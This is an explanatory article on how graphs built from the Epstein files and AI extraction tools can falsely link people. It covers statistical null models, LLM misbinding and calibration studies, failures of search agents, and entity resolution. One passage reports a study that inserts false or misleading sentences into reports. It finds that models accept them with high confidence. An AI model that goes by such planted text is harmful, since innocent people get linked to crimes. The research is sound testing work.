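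Two of the men were prominent businessmen whose names were already public elsewhere in the files. One had corresponded with Epstein. The FBI called the other a co-conspirator in a 2019 document, but his lawyers say that a prosecutor told them he was not a target, and nobody has charged him. The other four appeared only on the list. On Friday evening Blanche wrote that some of the names belonged to "completely random people" whom the FBI had picked for a line-up years earlier, and who had nothing to do with Epstein or Maxwell. The evidence for this is mainly the department's own statement, but the document also contained photographs of 20 people, which is consistent with a line-up. Khanna accepted that the four had no connection to Epstein, according to Briefly's *U.S. Rep. Ro Khanna walks back four of six names*, which summarises a Mercury News report. He blamed the department for hiding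 the names and then releasing them without explanation.

Both sides have a point. The department had four days to explain what the list was but did so only after the names had been in the news. Khanna could have held back the four names until someone explained the list, particularly since his colleague had already suggested it might be a line-up.

In a photo line-up, police place a suspect's picture among pictures of people they believe to be uninvolved, known as fillers. Most people in a typical line-up are therefore there because police do not suspect them. A program that linked everyone named in the same document would not account for this. It would draw 190 links among the 20 people on the list, including one from each of the four men to Epstein.

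One of the four names then led to a second error. The newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore identified it as a politician's, but the politician denied being the man in the files. Massie wrote, as the newspaper later reported, that he had good reason to believe the two men only shared a name. The politician was therefore wrongly linked to Epstein through a namesake who himself had no known tie to Epstein.

The day after Blanche's criticism, the Department of Justice published its own list in a report to Congress. The Act required it to name every government official and "politically exposed person" in the files. *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026) listed them all alphabetically and stated that some had exchanged many emails with Epstein or Maxwell, while others appeared only in passages unrelated to the case, such as press reports, but it did not mark which were which. PBS counted about 280 names,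 including Elvis Presley. Khanna and Massie are also on the list. According to The Daily Beast, Khanna objected that the list put Janis Joplin, who died when Epstein was 17, beside a man imprisoned for sexually abusing hundreds of young women.

### What a line means in graphs of the files

The department's search page was hard to use, so newsrooms and volunteers built better ones. The Reuters Institute interviewed editors at five news organisations about this work. The New York Times used AI to label documents and search them by meaning as well as exact words. Its reporters treated the results as tips to check. George Zornick of the Guardian worried that AI could misread context or overstate a person's connection to Epstein.

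Volunteers also turned the files into graphs, and the meaning of a line varies from graph to graph. *Epstein Files Visualizations* uses documents that a House committee released in November 2025, including law enforcement records and Epstein's own promotional material. A line in this graph means only that two names appear together. The graph has 31 names and 110 lines, so almost a quarter of the 465 possible pairs are linked.

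The Epstein Document Network Explorer, which began with the same committee's documents, uses Anthropic's language model Claude to extract more specific links. According to DrJesnil's copy of the project, the model reads each document and records who did what to whom. Another program then looks for similar names, and Claude decides whether they belong to one person. The graph normally shows people within three steps of Epstein and gives priority to those with the most connections.

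Recording the action is an improvement, because "A paid B" and "A criticised B" are different claims. But the picture shows a line in both cases, so a reader has to open the entry to learn which it is. In a notice reproduced in beSpacific's *Welcome to the Epstein Document Network Explorer*, the makers warn of likely errors and omissions and tell users to check each relationship against its document. That check can catch a wrong action but, as with the report on Daniel Marsh, it is less likely to catch two people wrongly merged into one.

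*Epstein Files · Network*, from the volunteer site epstein-data, gives the most candid account of such errors. Its graph follows fixed rules and combines emails, flights, hand-checked relationships and names in shared documents. The software first extracted 17,997 supposed people and organisations. The makers removed 5,016 as junk, including the words "Sent" and "Subject" from email headers, and merged another 3,877 misspelt or cut-off names with the correct ones. Roughly half of the original points were therefore not separate people or organisations. Even after the cleaning, 231 points were still junk from travel bookings, financial tables and news alerts.

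The makers also checked what the shared documents contained. Of the 2,002 documents that named former president Bill Clinton alongside someone else, about 71% mentioned him once in passing, for example in a news clipping about the 1992 election. They then ranked everyone by how often each person lay on the shortest paths between others, with and without the links from shared documents. Clinton and William Barr, who was attorney general when Epstein died, had looked central mostly because people had written about them. Without those links, Clinton fell from 81st to 1,379th and Barr from 174th to 8,611th, out of about 9,000 people.

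Photographs give stronger evidence of contact. *We identified more than 400 people in photos from the Epstein files* (Lee, 2026) describes a graph that links two people if they appear together in at least one image. Facial recognition software proposed matches using a 99% similarity threshold, and people checked every identification by hand. Two people in the same picture were usually in the same place, although they may only have attended the same party. A scanned sheet of line-up photographs would link people who may never have been in the same place, so a program should exclude such sheets before it draws any links.

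### The case for open search tools

Nobody can read 3.5 million pages, and most of the files would go unexamined if only large newsrooms could search them. Lee's team found 170 people whose presence in the photographs nobody had reported before. 404 Media tried an AI-made index of the House committee's documents and found that some of the transcripts were gibberish, but judged the project a good use of AI because the originals were so messy.

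One of the most important stories began when a BBC listener searched the files for initials, shortened names and places. According to Reuters Institute, she found an email suggesting that the former Prince Andrew had shared confidential documents with Epstein while he was a British trade envoy. Police arrested him in February 2026 on suspicion of misconduct in public office. A search for full names alone might have missed the email, so tools that recognise name variants can improve recall, but they also match more unrelated people because many people share the same initials.

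The benefit here came from search, which gave the listener a document she could judge. A graph is useful for choosing what to read next, but it is much easier to misread because it shows a connection before the reader has seen any document. The same problem affects EpsteIn, a tool that compares a user's LinkedIn contacts with names in the files. If a user has 500 contacts and one in a hundred happens to share a name with somebody in the files, the tool will report five false matches.

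### How many shared documents chance produces

A graph made from shared documents needs a null model, which estimates how many documents two names would share by chance. Suppose an archive has 10,000 documents, with one name in 200 of them and another in 150. If the names are unrelated, the first should appear in 2% of the second's documents, or 3 documents (150 × 0.02).

The hypergeometric test gives the probability of each possible overlap. Imagine marking the 200 documents that contain the first name, shuffling all 10,000 and drawing 150 at random for the second. The probability of drawing exactly k marked documents is

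P(k) = C(200, k) × C(9,800, 150 − k) / C(10,000, 150)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first term counts the ways to choose the k marked documents, the second counts the ways to choose the rest, and the denominator counts all possible draws. Adding up P(k) for the observed overlap and every larger one gives the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce an overlap at least that large.

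The last column of the table applies this to all 124,750 pairs among 500 names, assuming for simplicity that every pair has these same frequencies and that no pair has a real tie.

| Shared documents | Probability of at least that many | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 72,400 |
| 5 | 18% | 22,700 |
| 8 | 1.0% | 1,300 |
| 10 | 0.08% | 105 |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 0.04 |

Five shared documents are therefore unremarkable. Ten would be striking if an investigator had asked about only this pair, because the probability of that happening by chance is a little under one in a thousand. But an agent that checks every pair should expect to find about a hundred pairs with that kind of overlap by chance.

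Without such a test, people often keep only the links with the highest counts. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), a study of the kinds of source that Wikipedia and the AI-generated Grokipedia cite together, kept links with above-average counts and called the result descriptive rather than independent statistical evidence. Filtering by count is a reasonable way to simplify a picture, but in a search for associates it favours famous names, because two unrelated names that appear in 2,000 and 1,500 of the 10,000 documents would share about 300 by chance.

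The test also depends on accurate counts. Blanche wrote that one of the two businessmen appeared in the Epstein files "thousands of times", while a spokesperson for the same department put the number at nearly two hundred. If the first name in the example appeared in 2,000 documents and the software had found only 200, the expected overlap with the second name would be 30 instead of 3.

### Null models for documents of different lengths

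The hypergeometric test assumes that a name is equally likely to appear in any document. But an address book may list a thousand names and an email only two, so names appear together far more often in address books.

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 documents are long lists or news digests, and half of each name's appearances are in them. The first name is in 100 of the long documents and the second in 75, so by chance they should share 15 of those (100 × 75 / 500). They should share another 0.8 documents among the 9,500 short ones. The expected overlap is now about 16, so the ten shared documents that looked like a one-in-a-thousand event are fewer than we would expect by chance.

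A better null model holds fixed how many documents each name appears in and how many names each document contains. The program starts with a table that has a row for every name, a column for every document and a mark wherever a name appears. It repeatedly finds two documents that each contain a name the other lacks, and swaps those two names. Each swap changes which names appear together but preserves every row and column total. After many thousands of swaps, the table represents a random archive with the same totals as the real one.

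The program makes many such archives and counts how often a pair shares at least as many documents as in the real archive. With 10,000 random archives, it cannot reliably measure a probability much below 1 in 10,000, so very strict tests need either millions of archives or a formula that approximates the result.

Shuffling does not correct for copies. If ten people reply to an email and each reply quotes the original, two names in that email share 11 documents, but the documents record only one event. An agent should group copies and quoted threads before counting. It may also need to shuffle names only within one type of document or one period, so that a lawyer's name moves among court papers and not into flight logs.

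### Correcting for the number of pairs

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one for many comparisons, divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false link among 124,750 pairs below 5%, the program must require a p-value below 0.0000004 for each pair. Two names that appear in 200 and 150 documents would then need to share at least 15. This strict threshold suits claims that could ruin someone's reputation, but it also discards many real associations.

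Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a less severe method in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false links among those reported. The program sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, equal to its rank times the chosen rate divided by the number of tests. It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and reports that pair and every pair above it. For ten pairs and a rate of 10%, the calculation might go like this:

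| Rank | p-value | Limit | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.05 | No |
| 6 to 10 | above 0.2 | 0.06 to 0.10 | No |

The third pair exceeds its own limit but still counts, because the fourth is within its limit. Only the first two would count under Bonferroni's correction at 10%.

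Suppose 500 of the 124,750 pairs have p-values of 0.0004 or less. Chance alone would produce at most about 50 such pairs (124,750 × 0.0004), so about 10% of the 500 are probably false. In the example with 200 and 150 appearances, 11 shared documents would now be enough.

The guarantee holds when the tests are independent, and under some kinds of positive dependence. Pairs in a graph are not independent, because one badly merged name can cause errors in all the pairs that include it. A stricter version, by Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli, works under any kind of dependence. For 124,750 pairs, it makes every limit about 12 times smaller.

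When an agent corrects for multiple tests, it also has to count the pairs it looked at and dropped. If it picks the 100 most striking pairs out of 124,750 and corrects for only 100 tests, its p-value cutoff will be more than 1,200 times too high.

### Why a real association does not show wrongdoing

A small p-value means that the null model explains the overlap poorly, but it does not identify a better explanation. Two people may be named together because they committed a crime, but also because they worked for the same bank or appeared in the same news story. Epstein-data applies a Bonferroni-corrected test to its document links and requires at least five shared documents, yet the passing mentions of Clinton remained. Press coverage is a real reason for two names to appear together, so a test for chance is not designed to remove the links it creates.

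Some of the people most strongly associated with Epstein opposed him or were his victims. *Powerful people, random redactions* (Fowler and Diaz, 2026) shows an FBI diagram from the files that charts the network of his victims. Lawyers and investigators also appear repeatedly beside his name, and pilots are linked to everyone on their flights. If 500 people have a statistically solid tie to Epstein and 25 of them took part in his crimes, treating the tie as a sign of guilt has a precision of 5%, even though all 500 ties are real.

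The site Epstein Exposed advertises a "prosecution readiness" score for each person, calculated from seven kinds of evidence. If any of the seven raises the scores of people named in many documents, it will also raise the scores of victims and investigators. A prosecutor needs evidence of a specific act, which a count of shared documents can't provide.

An agent can reasonably use the test to choose which documents to read first. Suppose it opens the ten documents that contain both names in the example and finds six news digests, two contact lists and two copies of an email in which the first person introduces the second to a banker. It can report the introduction, with its date, and leave out the other eight documents.

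## True facts attached to the wrong target: two experiments with language models

An agent that opens every document behind a link can still misread why a name is there. A newspaper article about one fraud may mention an older one in its last paragraph, and an agent that collects every name on the page will connect the people in both frauds. Two 2026 experiments studied such errors. In the first, language models listed the attackers and methods in reports on computer break-ins. In the second, annotators looked for the decisive mistake in 1,243 failed web searches by AI agents. In both, most errors came from mishandling real material, and only a few came from inventing facts.

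### Extracting names from reports on cyberattacks

Security companies publish long reports on hacking campaigns, and analysts use them to chart which groups attack whom and how. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) ran two low-cost language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 315 of these reports and compared them with a more expensive model, GPT-6.1-Sol.

The models had to list the attacking groups, the vulnerabilities (software flaws with public identification numbers) and the attack techniques, such as an email with a malicious link. Qian compared each list with gold labels, the answers that count as correct in the scoring. Other researchers had compiled these labels earlier. The labels cover only the main items of each campaign, with at most two vulnerabilities per report.

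The scoring allowed for aliases, so a model got credit for "Winnti Group" where the label was "APT41". Any other item that wasn't in the labels counted as a false positive, even if the report mentioned it. The table gives the results for the 93 reports in the test set.

| Model | Items | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Groups | 96% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Vulnerabilities | 86% | 6% |
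| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Techniques | 81% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Groups | 98% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Vulnerabilities | 88% | 7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Techniques | 81% | 17% |

Across all the runs, recall ranged from 81% to 99% and precision from 3% to 34%. The models found most of the right items but added many others. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, listed an average of 15 vulnerabilities per report. GPT-6.1-Sol did no better on vulnerabilities, with 90% recall and 6% precision.

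### What the extra items were

Qian then sampled 360 extracted items and had two other language models check whether each one appeared in the report, whether it belonged to this incident, and whether its relation to the incident was right. A third model settled most of the disagreements. Qian weighted the sample to represent all the items that the two low-cost models had extracted from the test reports.

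| What the item was | Share |
|---|---|
| In the report, but only as background | 65.6% |
| Relevant to the incident, but not in the gold labels | 19.9% |
| Correct and in the gold labels | 10.0% |
| In the gold labels, but not relevant according to the annotators | 2.7% |
| Not supported by the report's text | 1.2% |
| Undecided, or relevant with the wrong relation | 0.6% |

Qian presents these figures as a breakdown of the false positives, but they include the 12.7% of items that matched the gold labels. Excluding those matches, about 75% of the false positives were background mentions, 23% were relevant items missing from the labels, and 1.4% had no support in the text. The 1.4% figure is a lower bound because the program that searched the text for each item accepted loose matches.

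A report on a 2017 bank break-in might mention, as background, that the method resembles that of a 2014 raid by another group, which exploited a different flaw. The model might then list that group and flaw along with those from the break-in. Both are real and appear in the report, but they belong to the 2014 raid.

This is misbinding in the broad sense. Qian uses the word more narrowly, for an item that belongs to the incident but is given the wrong role in it, and found only one of those among the 360. It is also debatable how much of the error is the model's, because a list of everything a report mentions makes no false claim unless someone reads it as a description of one attack. When Qian's prompt asked for only the main items, the F1 score for groups, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.68 to 0.79 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 0.64 to 0.80 for GLM-5.3-Flash. For vulnerabilities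 it rose by less than 0.02, so clearer instructions solved only part of the problem.

Precision figures are hard to interpret without knowing what counted as correct. The strict gold labels make precision look lower than an investigator would judge it. If relevant items outside the labels counted as correct, precision would be about 30% instead of about 13%. An earlier study of the same reports, which matched only the main items, put precision for vulnerabilities at 67% to 72%.

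The breakdown depends on the judgment of language models, and Qian had not yet had human experts check any of it. The two annotating models agreed well once Qian left out borderline items (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they may miss the same errors as the models they judged. The reports also come from one field and end around 2021. Background mentions were the largest group both in these reports, at 66%, and in a smaller set from 2022 to 2025, at 51%.

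### How an extra name becomes a false line

Suppose a report describes a campaign in which one group used two vulnerabilities, and a model lists three groups and 15 vulnerabilities from it. A program that links every group to every vulnerability draws 45 lines, of which two are real. The graph's precision is the product of the two lists' precisions, 1/3 × 2/15, or about 4%. Qian compared the extracted relations with the correct graph and found similarly poor results. GPT-6.1-Sol's relations for vulnerabilities had 75% recall and 5% precision.

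The problem gets worse when the program combines reports. If 30 reports mention the same notorious flaw as background, the program puts 435 pairs of campaigns two steps apart. A test for chance co-occurrence would not remove these links, just as it would not remove those from the press cuttings in the Epstein files.

### Confidence and a single false sentence

Qian also asked the models to state their confidence in each item, from 0 to 100. The models were badly calibrated. Their average confidence was above 80, but only between 5% and 32% of items were correct. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.53 to 0.94, where 0 is perfect. Almost all the confidence scores were between 80 and 100, so they were also of little use for ranking the items.

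Repeated sampling worked better. Qian ran each extraction five more times with some randomness and counted how often each item came back. Among the 30% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's groups that came back most often, precision was 50%, compared with 32% overall. All six combinations of model and item type improved by at least ten percentage points in the test set, the target Qian had set in advance, and four of the six improved by that much in the other reports. But precision was below 20% even for the best-ranked vulnerabilities, and 11 of the 13 top-ranked groups were wrong. A wrong item can rank highly if the model misreads the passage the same way every time.

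The last tests added one sentence to each of 45 reports. When the sentence falsely linked a vulnerability to the attack, DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted the link in 95.6% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in all of them, usually with high confidence. When it named the wrong organisation as the attacker, DeepSeek accepted the claim in 73.3% of cases and GLM in 95.6%. When it retracted a vulnerability correctly linked to the attack, DeepSeek dropped the vulnerability in 34.1% of cases and GLM in 76.2%.

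These results are less damning than they look. A model that has only the report cannot know that one sentence in it is false, and a human reader might accept it as well. They do show that high confidence reflects what the text states, so it gives no protection against a false source. Another test revealed a genuine reading error. Qian added a sentence about a fake vulnerability that explicitly called it unrelated to the case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still attached the vulnerability to the attack in 26.7% of the reports, and GLM-5.3-Flash in 4.5%. The stated confidence in these wrong links averaged 98. (GPT-6.1-Sol did not take any of the added-sentence tests.)

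### Why 1,243 searches failed

Qian's models received the right document, but a research agent also has to find it and then choose among several possible answers. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied that longer process in *SearchAuditor*. They ran eight agents, all built on open-weight models, on five sets of difficult search questions. Each agent could search the web and open pages. The resulting dataset, SearchAuditBench, contains the 1,243 runs that ended in a wrong answer and whose decisive mistake annotators could identify from the record.

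It contains only failures, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such agents fail. About half of the original runs with a gradable answer were wrong, but the questions came from benchmarks designed to be hard, so that figure is weak evidence about ordinary investigations.

An annotator gave each run a single cause, namely the earliest mistake that set it on the wrong path.

| Cause | What the agent did | Share |
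|---|---|---|
| Candidate Mismanagement | Kept, compared or updated its possible answers badly | 27.2% |
| Search Coverage Gap | Never looked for or opened the key evidence | 22.8% |
| Constraint Neglect | Accepted an answer despite a known conflict with the question | 19.1% |
| Unverified Source Reliance | Relied on a source without checking it | 16.5% |
| Entity-Relation Misbinding | Attached a relevant fact to the wrong target | 11.3% |
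| Unsupported Answer | Gave an answer without evidence, with no more specific cause | 3.0% |

Entity-Relation Misbinding accounts for 141 of the runs. It includes confusing two people with the same name, giving one company's attribute to another, reversing a relation (such as who bought whom), and combining facts that belong to different candidates. The fact may be correct, but the agent attaches it to the wrong target. Treating D. Marsh's warehouse firm as Daniel Marsh's would be an example.

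Candidate Mismanagement is the most common cause. An agent may settle on a candidate that fits only the most striking clues, or drop a good candidate without a proper comparison. It may also keep its first answer after finding better evidence for another, or keep searching without using what it has found to decide. The category applies only if the right candidate or relevant evidence appeared in the run. If the agent never looked for it, the cause is a Search Coverage Gap.

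Labelling each run with only one cause probably hides some misbinding. If an agent settles on the wrong man and later attributes another man's job to him, only the first mistake counts. The boundaries between causes are also somewhat subjective, since only one annotator labelled each run, after a language model had suggested where the error might be.

### Two searches that settled too early

One of the failed runs looked for a person's surname from three clues. The first was that the person had an economics degree and, as of 2016, had dreamt of living in America. The second was that a 2022 article reported that people on social media, including someone from the person's old school, had called the person ugly, and that the person had begun dating their spouse at 22. The third was that the spouse was American-born and had a father with an investment firm.

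The agent, which ran on the model Kimi-K2.6, began by searching for phrases from the question. One result was a page from a crossword-solving site that repeated part of the question and added the words "South Sudanese economist". On its second turn, the agent took this as a clue to the person's identity. It searched for South Sudanese economists, found a prominent one, and then searched for his name together with each remaining clue. It never found reliable evidence that he fitted them all, but it still answered with his surname, which was wrong.

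Liang and colleagues classified this as Unverified Source Reliance because the agent's first mistake was trusting the crossword page. Once the agent put the economist's name in its queries, it mostly got pages about him, and the right person was unlikely to appear in the results.

Common clues also leave many candidates. Suppose ten million people could be the answer, one in 100 has an economics degree, and one in 200 has a spouse born in the United States. If the two facts are independent, 500 people have both, so someone who fits both clues has a 1 in 500 chance of being the right person. The 2022 article was a much more distinctive clue. The annotator suggested going back, ignoring the crossword page and looking for that article first.

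*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which premature commitment led to misbinding. The question was about a snooker match and gave details of both players' scores, the referee and the loser's career. The loser had turned professional after 2010 and before 2017. The run went wrong in four steps.

1. The agent picked the 2021 UK Championship final, between Zhao Xintong and Luca Brecel, before checking most of the clues.
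2. It called this a strong candidate and looked up when Zhao had turned professional. The answer was 2016.
3. It spent several searches on the referee and did not find the date it needed.
4. It used Zhao's date to satisfy the clue about the loser, although Zhao had won the match, and then finished without looking for another match.

The date and the player were both right, but the agent assigned the fact to the wrong role. It had already chosen the match, which gave it a reason to make the clue fit. Because that choice came first, this run would probably count as Candidate Mismanagement under the rule that Liang and colleagues used.

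Wang and colleagues collected 2,790 runs by agents using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. They divided each run into stages and marked the stages that contained a harmful error. Only 2.9% of search stages did, compared with 60.5% of the stages in which an agent chose between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it wrote its answer. Part of this gap comes from the definition of an error, which included unjustified commitments but not fruitless searches.

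They also found errors in 36.9% of the runs that reached the right answer. An investigator therefore cannot assume that the evidence for a name is sound because the name is correct.

### More searching

In SearchAuditBench, 22.8% of the failures came from missing the key evidence, and more searching could have prevented some of them. In 25.0% of cases, which overlap slightly with the first group, the agent had already retrieved text containing the correct answer word for word, usually before or at the decisive error, so it did not need another search to find it. The answer may still have been hard to recognise, because the average run retrieved about 49,000 tokens of text, roughly the length of a short novel.

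Agents made a mean of 16.7 more tool calls after the decisive error. These were 45% of all calls in the collection, and none led the agent back to the right answer. In the lender's case, such an agent would settle on the wrong Marsh and then carefully research his business partners.

Liang and colleagues also compared the eight agents. Those that searched most had the smallest share of failures from missing evidence, 16% to 19%, while those that searched least had 29% to 33%. They conclude that extra searching moves failures to later stages rather than removing them. The shares alone cannot establish that, because they would also shift if searching removed some failures and left the rest unchanged. Suppose an agent fails on 60 of 100 questions, 18 for lack of evidence and 42 for other reasons. If more searching fixes nine of the 18, the agent fails on 51, and the share that lacked evidence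 drops from 30% to 18%. The share with other causes rises from 70% to 82%, although there are still 42 of them.

Other evidence also suggests that extra effort can help. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 900 tasks, many of which asked for a complete list of answers. Running Google's Gemini Deep Research agent eight times instead of once raised the share of fully correct results from 67% to 86%. Separate runs can start from different candidates, whereas one long run keeps its early mistake. However, if a task counts as solved when any of the eight lists is right, the user still has to work out which list to trust.

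Retrieving more text does not ensure that an agent uses it. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* that several research systems relied heavily on what they retrieved early and used much less of what came later, even when the later material was more relevant. The researchers call this an anchor effect. It fits the pattern of early commitment, but their measure is based on which passages supported the systems' claims and does not show why a system ignored the others.

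### Stronger models

In Qian's experiment, GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger and more expensive model, added about as many irrelevant vulnerabilities as the low-cost models. This was one comparison under a strict scoring rule, and newer models may do better. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, the stronger agents gave many more complete answers than the weaker ones, but they still added wrong items to otherwise complete lists. Gemini Deep Research did so in 10.3% of tasks and GPT-5 Pro in 8.1%. The weakest model did so in only 1.9%, mainly because it rarely found all the right answers.

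Model strength seems to matter more for invented claims. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors in three open-source systems that write long reports with citations. They used "hallucination" for a statement that went beyond the material the agent had received, and counted missing or incomplete citations separately. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in the final reports of Nvidia's AI-Q and 11% of those in MS-Agent, both of which used strong models for the final stage. In TrajectoryKit, which used a much smaller model throughout, hallucinations made up 95% of the errors. TrajectoryKit often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

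The three systems also differ in design, so the model may not explain the whole gap. Even so, it is unsafe to assume that a small, cheap model makes mostly misbinding errors just because Qian's models did.

How often models invent facts also depends on the task. Qian's models copied names from a document they were given, which leaves little room for invention. Zhan and colleagues tested six systems that write full research reports, on 100 tasks chosen because they tend to produce errors. Between 10% and 15% of the systems' claims had no support in anything they had retrieved. Another 7% to 21% cited a document that did not support the claim, although a different retrieved document did. On tasks like these, inventions are common enough to need a separate check.

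### Checks for invented facts

The usual way to check for an invented statement is to look for it in its source. Qian's figures suggest that a check which only looks for the name would pass nearly 99% of the false positives, since the names are in the reports. Checking the source would help a little more with the failures in SearchAuditBench, but an answer there can be wrong even if a page supports every fact. The 1.2% figure for unsupported items in Qian's study can't be compared directly with the 3.0% figure for unsupported answers in SearchAuditBench, because the first is a share of extracted items, right and wrong, and the second is a share of failed runs that had no earlier cause.

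A better check is whether the item belongs to this event or this person. Qian had each model check its own extractions this way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked 93.3% of the true items as relevant to the incident, but also 92.5% of the false positives that appeared in the report. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.01, so the check was almost useless. GLM-5.3-Flash marked 87.1% of the true items and 50.1% of the false ones as relevant, a ratio of 1.7. That would raise an item's chance of being right from 28% to about 41%. Before relying on a check like this, an investigator should test it on some background mentions to see how many it rejects.

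It also helps to keep the original passage attached to each claim. Hirsch and colleagues found that AI-Q made mistakes in 3.8% of the excerpts it took from single documents, but in 62% of the sentences it wrote when summarising all the results of a search. The 62% figure includes faulty citations as well as unsupported statements. When the researchers gave the final stage the original excerpts instead of an intermediate agent's notes, the share of citations that supported their claims rose from 88% to 94%.

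A general reminder seems to help little once an agent has settled on the wrong candidate. Liang and colleagues took 213 failed runs by Kimi-K2.6 on a newer set of questions and tried several ways to correct them. Telling the agent to reconsider at the point of the suspected error fixed 12 runs. Starting again from the original question fixed 20, perhaps because the agent could no longer see its earlier reasoning. Instructions from another model that named the candidate to reject or the clue to recheck fixed 37, the most of any method, but left the other 176 answers wrong.

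## Language models deciding whether two records are the same person

In entity resolution, a model reads two records and decides whether they describe the same person or company. This is simpler than choosing between several candidates, the step where many of the searches in the last section failed. Fellegi and Sunter's match weights score the records field by field, whereas a language model reads both as a whole and can use general knowledge, such as that Bill is short for William. In tests from 2026, models matched records very well when most of the records had a true match. They are likely to do much worse when few records have one, as in a search for rare links.

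### Names on sanctions lists

Banks must check their customers against government lists of people and companies under sanctions. OpenSanctions combines 293 sources from 31 countries. The same person often appears on several lists under different spellings, so its analysts decide which records belong together. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) turns 755,540 of these decisions into a public test for matching programs.

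A program selected pairs of records that had something in common, such as part of a name or a phone number. Analysts then compared each pair side by side and did outside research on unclear cases. They judged 76.9% of the pairs to be matches. The analysts often had incomplete evidence, so a model that disagrees with them is not always wrong.

Smith and colleagues compared language models with a rule-based matcher that helps OpenSanctions' analysts. The matcher calculates 18 features, such as how similar the names are and whether the birth dates agree, and combines them into a probability. In the test, it treated any pair with a probability above 0.15 as a match.

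Their main measure was the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives results for models without optimised instructions or worked examples. The false positive rates in the last column are calculated from the published error shares.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
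| Always answering "same" | 77% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Rule-based matcher | 84% | 99% | 91% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 99% | 94% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 96% | 99% | 98% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98% | 99% | 99% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 99% | 99% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 92% | 95% | 3% |

The rule-based matcher had an F1 of 91%, but a program that always answered "same" would score 87%, because most of the pairs match. The best language models were far better at rejecting false matches. Small differences between them mean little, since Smith and colleagues tested some models on as few as 800 pairs.

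The rule-based matcher accepts so many false matches partly because of its low threshold. Missing a sanctioned person costs a bank more than having an employee look at a false match. Out of 10,000 pairs, the matcher would miss only about 40 real matches but pass 9,070 pairs to reviewers, 1,410 of them false. This works if people review the results, but if an agent copied them straight into a report, the report would contain all 1,410 false positives.

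Raising the threshold would remove some of these errors, but not all. Pakistan's list of proscribed persons includes two men called Khalid Mehmood, who have different fathers, home towns and national identity numbers. The matcher scored the pair at 0.98, so even a threshold of 0.95 would have merged them. *Entity Resolution in Practice* reports the same limit on six other datasets, where moving the threshold only traded precision for recall. Precision improved only when the researchers added fixed rules that could block a match. A rule that blocks a match when identity numbers clearly differ would have kept the two men's records separate.

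The best choice of model also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Per 10,000 pairs, GPT-4o would accept about 90 false matches and miss 70 real ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 would accept about 60 and miss 610. Opus is preferable only if a false match is at least 18 times as bad as a missed one. A false match may be that harmful in a report that accuses someone of fraud, but probably not in a first screening that people will check.

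### What the instructions assumed

Smith and colleagues instructed the models to look for contradictions, to answer "same" unless they found one, and not to treat missing details as evidence of a difference. This default is sensible when three quarters of the pairs match, but it would be bad for the lender's agent. The 2012 notice about "D. Marsh" gives no date of birth or address, so nothing in it can contradict the record of Daniel Marsh. The instructions would lead a model to merge the two records, although the name alone gives only about a 1 in 340 chance that they describe the same person.

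Precision also depends on the share of pairs that match. If only 1% of the pairs matched and GPT-4o kept the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would fall from 99% to about 20%. The real figure might be higher, because the test pairs were chosen for their similarity and a random pair of strangers is easier to reject.

The language models typically erred by missing matches. Some matches were missed because of transliteration, the conversion of a name from one script to another, since the Russian name Юрий may appear as Yuri, Iouri or Jurij. Others were missed because the models took a small difference in a date or an identity number as proof of two people when it was only a typing mistake. Considering the size of the difference would help. The identity numbers of the two Khalid Mehmoods differ in 10 of their 13 digits, which is unlikely to be a typing mistake.

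Transliteration can also make different names look identical. "Wang Wei", for example, can stand for several Chinese names. In *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I*, She, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 81,177 distinct author names from Chinese physics journals. Converting the characters to the Latin alphabet left only 68,601 distinct names. An agent that searches only English-language pages will therefore find more namesakes than one that can compare the original characters.

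### Researchers with the same co-authors

When names are ambiguous, a matching program can also compare people's contacts. A method by She and colleagues merges two author records with the same name if they share even one co-author. This is often right because researchers tend to work with the same people repeatedly. But colleagues in one laboratory also share co-authors, and some of them have similar names.

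In *Beyond coauthorship*, Choi (2026) tested Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet on this problem while building a network of transport researchers. Each model judged 372 pairs of author records that had the same surname, the same first initial and at least two shared co-authors. Both models answered "same person" with a confidence of at least 0.8 for seven pairs. Choi reviewed these manually and found that six were correct. The seventh merged two Korean researchers named Kim, whose given names, Jeongheon and Jaeik, are clearly different. Choi concluded that the shared co-authors had misled both models.

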